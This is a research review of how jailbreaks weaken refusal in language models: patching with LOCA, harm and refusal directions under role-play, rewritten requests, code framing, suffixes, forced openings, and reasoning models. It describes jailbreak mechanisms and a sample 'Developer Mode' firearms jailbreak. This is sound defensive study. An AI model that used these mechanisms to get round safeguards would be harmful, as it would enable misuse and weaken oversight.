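The jailbreaks came from the dataset behind *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, which contains 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. Kumar and Ahuja set aside a fifth of them for testing and kept the pairs in which the model had refused the original request but complied with the jailbreak. They allowed up to 20 changes per pair.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Layer from which refusal generally returned | Average number of changes |
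|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 222 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which 140 tested | 36 | 9 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many pairs it used for the main results. The text gives the numbers in the table, but a caption for the Llama and Gemma 3 results mentions 50 jailbreak requests. The difference affects how certain the best results are. In Llama, LOCA succeeded on every pair at layer 7. If there were 225 pairs, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.3%, but if there were 50, it could be as high as 6%. The text also reports complete success for Gemma 2 at layer 38, which must refer to Gemma 3 because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers.

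For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja adapted the methods of Lee and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues to select individual changes. Both adapted methods often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. These comparisons also partly control for damage to the model. In Kwon's experiments, disruption alone could make a jailbroken model refuse, but here 20 changes in the wrong places usually didn't.

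Success in these figures means only that the model's most likely first token matches the one for the refused request. Kumar and Ahuja had a judge grade complete replies for 50 Llama pairs, and LOCA again prevented more jailbreaks than either earlier method. But they generated those replies after making all 20 changes, so the test doesn't show that six changes are enough for a complete refusal.

A refusal opening can easily lead into an answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that when Qwen 3 1.7B was made to begin with a refusal on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly, only about a third of the replies became full refusals. Those questions concerned obscure or recent facts, not harm, and a safety refusal may be more stable once it has begun. Still, the average of six is best read as the number of changes that restore the opening. Pairs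 in which both replies start with the same word are also a problem, because $K$ is small from the outset and gives LOCA little signal.

### Why a single averaged estimate does worse

Kumar and Ahuja tested two simpler versions of LOCA on Gemma 2, both of which ranked all the changes only once. One computed a separate gradient for each token, and the other averaged the gradient over tokens, as the earlier methods do. The full method did better than both on every measure. It took about seven seconds to choose 20 changes, compared with less than two for the earlier methods on the same hardware.

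Averaging the slope over tokens loses information because the same feature can have opposite effects at different tokens. If its slope is −2 at one token and 2 at another, the average is 0, so a change that would help at either token has an estimated effect of 0. Averaging also gives a feature the same slope at every token, so the ranking of tokens for that feature depends only on the gap between the prompts. The ranking therefore favours the tokens where the prompts differ most, even if later layers don't use the feature there. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that adding up gradients over all tokens might hide such differences.

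Computing a separate gradient for each token still isn't enough if the changes are ranked only once. In the worked example, a single ranking puts T5 second. Patching T5 after T4 would have lowered $K$ from 2.2 to about 1.9, and the model would still have opened with "Sure". When many features overlap, a list of 20 changes could contain many near-duplicates.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found strong interactions of this kind when they did the opposite and removed features until models stopped refusing. Many of the features they needed to remove were inactive on the prompts, including 77 of 110 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they left the inactive features in place, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 of 861 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the active features probably switches on others that can also produce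 refusal, which a ranking based on the original activations would miss. It is uncertain whether restoring refusal involves equally strong interactions, but LOCA's advantage over its one-shot version suggests that interactions matter there too.

LOCA can miss some combinations of features even though it recomputes gradients. Suppose refusal needs two features together, as in $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, and the jailbreak has set both to 0. The gradients for both features are 0, so they give LOCA no basis for selecting either, although raising both would restore refusal. The sets of changes LOCA finds are small, but a smaller set may exist.

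### From the user's message to the template tokens

Kumar and Ahuja also recorded where LOCA made its changes. What they call instruction tokens covers the whole user message, including any jailbreak text, so it is broader than the request itself. In Llama, they compared three layers:

| Layer | Location of the changes | Type of token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | mostly in the user's message | no clear preference for words or punctuation |
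| 7 | no strong preference | no clear preference |
| 15 | mostly template tokens, with a noticeable share in the user's message | almost entirely punctuation |

Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern in layers 5, 10 and 15. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the model first represents harm at the end of the instruction, and refusal then forms at the template tokens.

The shift from the user's message to the template tokens follows from the architecture, because the template tokens start with the same vectors in both prompts and a patch in the user's message has no effect after the last attention step. The experiment adds the timing, showing that most of the useful changes are already at the template tokens by layer 15 of Llama's 32.

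Raw shares also understate how much the template tokens matter. In one jailbreak from the study, the user's message has several hundred tokens, while Llama's template adds only about five after it. If LOCA chose positions at random, fewer than 1% of its changes would be at template tokens. So even if its changes at layer 7 were split equally between the template and the message, each template token would be far more likely to be chosen than a token in the message.

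The result for punctuation is harder to interpret because the study counted every template token as punctuation, including the word "assistant", so any shift towards template tokens also counts as a shift towards punctuation. But almost all the changes in layer 15 were at punctuation, and a noticeable share of them were in the user's message, so many of the changes there must have been at real punctuation marks. This doesn't conflict with Mu and colleagues' finding that punctuation in suffixes tends to get low weights as input, because by the middle layers a full stop can carry information from everything before it.

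### One jailbreak explained in two layers

The paper's main example is a jailbreak that tells Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to obtain firearms illegally. LOCA restored the opening of the refusal with either two changes in layer 11 or five in layer 3.

| Layer | Token | What the feature responds to | Change | $K$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant" in the template | the same token after harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
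| 11 | closing bracket and full stop | requests to generate code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" in the template | newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | closing bracket and full stop | full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | another full stop | full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
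| 3 | marker that closes the user's turn | the same marker after harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

A plausible interpretation of the changes in layer 11 is that the jailbreak had weakened a signal that normally follows harmful requests, and that "Developer Mode" had made the prompt look like a harmless request for code. It is harder to tell whether the first feature represents harm or refusal, because the model refuses most of the requests that activate it.

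The changes in layer 3 are much harder to interpret. It isn't obvious why text about chemical companies should matter, and the last change produced a refusal even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. They say that interpreting Llama's early layers is slow and error-prone, and they found Gemma 2 even harder, perhaps because its autoencoders were trained on general text rather than chats.

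Other studies report similar problems with features. Prakash and colleagues asked three people to label a sample of features by the kinds of harm each represented. The majority answers matched labels based on the features' activations only 13.42% of the time. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. A patch can therefore affect refusal even when the feature's label is wrong, and another autoencoder might split the same change across different features.

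### Token matching and optimised suffixes

Template tokens match naturally between the jailbreak prompt and the refused request, but the pairing of tokens within the user's message is arbitrary. LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired those tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in the refused request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. If so, a successful patch shows that adding the signal at a particular token is enough to restore the refusal's opening, but not that the jailbreak had removed the signal from that token.

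This matters particularly for suffixes. Suppose a 7-token request has a 21-token suffix. LOCA repeats each token of the bare request four times to match the jailbreak's 28 tokens, so it pairs the jailbreak's second token with the first token of the bare request. The gap between them comes from comparing two different words, since the suffix cannot affect the tokens before it. LOCA could therefore select a request token that the suffix left unchanged. Matching each request token to itself would fix this but leave the suffix tokens unmatched.

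The localisation results also combine many kinds of jailbreak, in proportions that depend on which attacks worked on each model. So the changes LOCA finds in the user's message may mostly reflect jailbreaks that rewrite or surround the request, not those that add a suffix. For optimised suffixes, LOCA is most reliable on the template tokens, because each has an exact counterpart in the paired prompt.

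## Role-play, rewritten requests and reasoning models

A suffix comes after the request, so it can weaken refusal only at positions after the request. Role-play text around a request, or a rewording of it, can also change how the model represents the request itself. Other failures begin in the first words of the reply. A weaker refusal signal at the template tokens may explain some of these failures, but not all of them.

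### Harm and refusal signals in three types of jailbreak

Chua and colleagues measured activation along the harmfulness and refusal directions during three types of successful jailbreak: those that gave the model a persona to play, those found by PAIR, a search that rewrites requests, and those that presented the request as a programming task. The readings below come from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions are well separated.

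| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness at the end of the user's message | Refusal at the template tokens | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | high | suppressed | strong |
| Request rewritten by a search | negative | active | strong |
| Code framing | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | moderate |

The role-play result resembles the account drawn from suffixes, in which the model still represents harm but refusal is weakened. The study didn't measure suffixes, so the comparison depends on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues.

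The rewritten requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them even though its refusal signal was active. Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moves activations away from the refusal direction, and so did Coalson and Hong. These findings may be compatible, since the refusal signal can be well above its level for harmless prompts and still below its level for the original request.

The low harm reading for rewritten requests may be partly due to their wording. It was negative in nearly all layers and especially low in layers 0 to 4, where little processing of a request's meaning has taken place. Readings at the end of a message also depend heavily on which token comes last. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes harmful requests resemble educational questions.

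The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. Role-play and rewritten requests both had moderate to high readings on both directions, and only code framing looked the same as in Llama.

Chua and colleagues derived two more directions from the first 32 reply tokens to follow the signals into the reply. They subtracted harmless answers from harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction, and harmful answers from refusals to get a refusal direction. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. But harmful answers also differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary, so the reading may only reflect the text already written. They also took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that type of jailbreak, which makes the signals look stronger than an average over the reply would.

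HARC, the paper's proposed training method, teaches a model to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. A judge scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. In Llama, the score for rewritten requests fell from 0.47 to 0.06, while the score for code framing fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. Chua and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to code-framed prompts lacking a harm signal that the training could strengthen.

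Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals lowered the score for rewritten requests just as far, to 0.05, so that drop isn't evidence for the explanation. The code-framing results are more informative, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the code-framing score to 0.46, while a version of HARC that worked only on the reply lowered it to 0.22. This fits a harm signal that appears only once the model starts to answer, though each figure comes from one training run and 100 prompts.

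### Why two kinds of search find different triggers

Suppose the refusal signal at the template tokens is $g \times h$, where $h$ is the harm signal at the end of the request and $g$ is the share of it that reaches the template tokens. Suppose also that the model refuses when the refusal signal is above 3. For a plain request, $h = 6$ and $g = 1$, so the refusal signal is 6 and the model refuses.

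A suffix search cannot change $h$, so it can succeed only by reducing $g$ to 0.5 or less. A search that rewrites the request can instead lower $h$ to 2 and leave $g$ at 1. Both searches end in compliance, but the suffix trace does not show which wordings lower $h$, and the rewriting trace may show little about what lowers $g$. Returning $h$ to 6 would restore refusal only for the rewritten request, while raising the signal at the template tokens would restore it for both.

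GCG also rewards an affirmative opening, while a rewriting search typically grades the whole reply and so can keep a request however the answer begins. A rewriting search can also drift towards a milder request, in which case a lower harm reading would be correct. To rule this out, a study would need people to compare the original and rewritten requests.

This simple model predicts a weak refusal signal whenever $h$ is low, but Chua and colleagues did not find this for rewritten requests in Llama. Either some of the refusal signal in those cases must come from something other than the harm reading at the end of the message, or the refusal direction must respond to features that don't lead to refusal.

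### Role-play and the loss of contrast before the reply

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role-play in much more detail. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same four role-play prompts. Across four models and two sets of requests, the role-play prompts lowered average refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

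Their main measure compares two differences in activations. Let $r$ be the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones when the requests stand alone, and let $\delta$ be the same difference inside the role-play. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the role-play leaves the original contrast at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains. For example, if $r = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$, the score is $7/25 = 0.28$. The table gives the range of scores across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with each model's score averaged over the last quarter of its layers.

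| Position | Role-play ended the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Template tokens | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The contrast at the request was about the same whether or not the role-play worked, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain these jailbreaks. The contrast at the template tokens fell to about 0.3 under role-play even when the model refused, and fell slightly further when the role-play worked. Most of the drop therefore doesn't distinguish successful role-play from failed role-play.

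Chowdhury and colleagues describe the pattern as a weakened relay between harm and refusal, but caution that they haven't isolated a failure to pass information on. Instructions placed after the request can't affect the request's activations, so some of the difference between the two positions follows from the architecture. In the Llama and Qwen comparisons, the plain requests also had a system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the system message probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

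Adding the missing contrast back at the template tokens restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. When the contrast was removed from plain requests, the models did not refuse in up to 96.8% of cases. Both figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, tested on the same requests used to compute the directions. In a later test on separate requests, reversing the change caused by the scenario made the models refuse more harmful requests. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edit adds refusal without restoring the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

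The study also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Across three models, 13.9% of plain harmful requests received harmful answers. Adding only the scenario raised this to 19.3%, and adding only the closing instructions raised it to 26.4%. Using both raised it to 65.8%, about twice the 32% expected if their separate effects were added together. Adding the persona as well raised it to 80.2%. Testing each part alone would have badly underestimated its effect, much as deleting one word at a time can miss redundant words. However, the judge marked about 16% of all replies as uncertain, and the apparent interaction could disappear if enough of those labels were wrong.

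In Llama, activation patching traced much of the role-play scenario's effect to three attention heads in layer 15. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, while patching random groups of heads had no comparable effect. It is less clear what property these heads represent. They seemed to respond to whether the prompt was a request to carry out an activity or to analyse it, but swapping outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the results.

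### Forced openings, steering and detection

A forced affirmative opening starts at R1, after every prompt token, so it cannot change any activation in the prompt. Kwon used such openings to change the model's behaviour almost completely while keeping the prompt's harm signal intact. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a classifier at the last prompt token gave an average harm score of 0.975 to requests that the model answered after a forced opening, 0.966 to requests it refused without one, and 0.055 to harmless requests.

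The harm signal still had some influence. A weaker opening left 41 requests refused and 29 answered, and harm scores predicted which ones were refused somewhat better than chance (0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). The strong opening seems to outweigh the harm signal, which fits Kwon's earlier finding that the opening works mainly through ordinary text continuation.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction during the forced reply. At one layer and strength, it did so for 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for random vectors of the same length. On new requests, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the direction over the first half of the reply worked as well as adding it throughout. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal for just 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first generated position did so for 9%. The forced opening therefore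 suppresses refusal over several early tokens.

The same direction failed as a general way to steer the model. Adding it at every position, including the prompt, made the model refuse 58% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones. When Kwon added it only during the reply, the model refused 12% of harmless requests. A wider search over layers and strengths found no setting that restored refusal selectively. A direction derived by comparing refused and answered requests under the weaker opening restored no refusals at any strength.

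Kwon got better results with a different vector, the average activation early in ordinary refusals minus the average at the same positions in forced replies. Adding it restored refusal for 74% of new harmful requests, compared with 0% for a random vector, and raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. Kwon attributes the success to using the model's full state instead of a single direction, but this difference is also a single vector. It contains whatever distinguishes writing a refusal from writing a harmful answer, so it may work by making the model continue as if it had already begun to refuse.

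The harm signal was much more useful for detection than for steering. The classifier flagged every harmful request in the test and no ordinary harmless ones. A signal that accompanies harm is enough for detection, even if later layers don't use it to decide on refusal, as steering requires. However, the test showed only that the classifier could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the classifier reads a position before the opening. It wrongly flagged 12% of safe questions that sound alarming, and its average score for unsafe requests from a different dataset was only 0.49. Training it on more varied requests increased the false-alarm rate to 64%.

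### Refusal at the start of reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same Llama and Qwen families. The reasoning models gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests that used no jailbreak.

To find out where refusal weakens, the researchers derived a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer of the instruction-tuned model. They removed the attention heads that seemed to contribute most to refusal and recorded how the activations changed. They then measured both models along the same vectors at each token $t$ and averaged the results over all $L$ layers:

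$$\text{reading}_t = \frac{v_1 \cdot x_t^{(1)} + \dots + v_L \cdot x_t^{(L)}}{L}$$

where $x_t^{(l)}$ is the activation in layer $l$. The vectors affected the reasoning models too. In the 8B Llama-based model, steering along them lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 21%, and steering against them raised it to 75%.

The two kinds of model had fairly similar readings while processing a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reading stayed high in the instruction-tuned models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. Yang and colleagues measured how much the gap widened, relative to the average size of the readings before and after. For example, if the instruction-tuned model stays at 4 while the reasoning model falls from 3.5 to 0.5, the gap grows by 3 and the average size is 3, so the measure is 100%. Across 100 harmful prompts, the measure was 189% for the 8B Llama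 pair, 20% for the 7B Qwen pair and 100% for the 14B Qwen pair.

The harmless-prompt control weakens the claim that this drop is a failure specific to harmful requests. The 8B model, which had the largest drop on harmful prompts, also showed a noticeable drop on harmless ones. The signal stayed fairly stable on harmless prompts only in the 7B model, where the drop on harmful prompts was smallest.

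The first token itself may explain some of the drop. Reasoning models usually begin with "Okay" or "Alright", while instruction-tuned models often begin a refusal with "I". When Kwon forced harmless openings onto harmful requests, the harm reading at those positions fell even lower than with the jailbreak's opening. A reading at a generated token therefore partly reflects the token itself.

Yang and colleagues tested whether changing how the models begin their reasoning would make them safer. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

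| Change | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| Reasoning starts with the word "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning starts with an eight-token safety sentence | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal vectors added at the first generated token | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Learned embedding at the start of reasoning | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Learned embedding at the start of the prompt | 64.9 | 41.9 |

A single safety-related token had a large effect, and a longer sentence did no better. The learned embedding, a vector trained to act as an artificial token, was even more effective at the start of reasoning. An embedding trained the same way for the start of the prompt didn't help, so position matters. The table doesn't include a neutral opening word for comparison. Replacing "Okay" with any unexpected word might disrupt the usual continuation, and in Kwon's experiments disruption alone could restore refusal.

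The learned embedding also increased needless refusals, and it protected less well against jailbreaks. GCG suffixes still succeeded 25.3% of the time on the 8B model and 16.0% on the 7B model, down from 62.0% and 64.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that strong jailbreaks first change the model's assessment of harm. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the assessment at the request tokens. The explanation would therefore apply to suffixes only if they change a later assessment.

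### Task words in the attribution results

Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to find which prompt tokens lead a reasoning model to begin with "Okay". For a request to write a detailed tutorial on making a bomb, "Write", "detailed", "tutorial" and a line break received most of the attribution, and "bomb" received much less. The table summarises the results for a larger set of harmful requests. The ratio is the highest attribution for a task or formatting token divided by the highest for a harmful token.

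| Model | Requests the reasoning model refused: ratio | Requests it answered harmfully: ratio | Average rank of first harmful token, refused / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 / 5.63 |
| Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 / 3.72 |

Task words rank above harmful words in both the instruction-tuned and the reasoning models, but they dominate more in the reasoning models. Harmful words also rank slightly higher in the reasoning models, so those models don't simply ignore them.

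Another problem with the comparison is that the attributions explain opposite outputs. The researchers scored "Okay" against "Sorry" for the reasoning models and "Sorry" against "Okay" for the instruction-tuned models. Suppose a task word adds 3 to a single model's score for "Okay" over "Sorry" and a harmful word subtracts 2. Reversing the outputs changes these attributions to −3 and +2. If the ratio uses signed attributions, switching the output could make the same model appear to favour different words. A better test would use the same output for both types of model and then delete the highest-ranked words.

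Opening with "Okay" is also a poor sign that a reasoning model will comply. The reasoning models usually began this way even when they eventually refused, and their last layers suppressed refusal words whether they went on to refuse or comply. The attribution results help explain how reasoning starts, but they don't identify which words determine the final answer.

Other studies suggest that much of the decision whether to refuse comes later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a sharp drop in the refusal signal in the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The signal could fall when reasoning starts, recover as the model reasons about the request, and fall again before the answer, but the studies measured refusal in different ways.

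In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) used the same 8B model to test the influence of the reasoning text directly. Steering against refusal reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, the figure rose to 94%, and with the new text in place, about half of this effect remained after the steering stopped. The reasoning text can therefore affect whether this model refuses or complies, independently of the intervention on the activations.

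### Common final steps and separate mechanisms

Suffixes and role-play have the most in common. With both, the harm signal remains at the request while the refusal signal weakens at the template tokens, and strengthening the refusal signal there can stop the jailbreak. The similarity of the signals before any intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the effect of the interventions, because adding refusal also affects harmless requests.

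Forced openings cannot share that step, because they leave the template tokens unchanged, but they may share a later one. When a suffix or role-play prompt makes the model begin with agreement, the model could then continue from that agreement as it would from a forced opening. This can't be the whole effect of suffixes, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many still increased compliance after the researchers had supplied the opening.

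Rewritten requests and code framing need an additional explanation because the harm signal is already low at the request itself. If the model never represents the request as harmful, restoring the path from harm to refusal would do little. Reasoning models need a separate explanation because they can begin with "Okay" and still refuse, whereas in other chat models the first words of the output often determine whether the model refuses.
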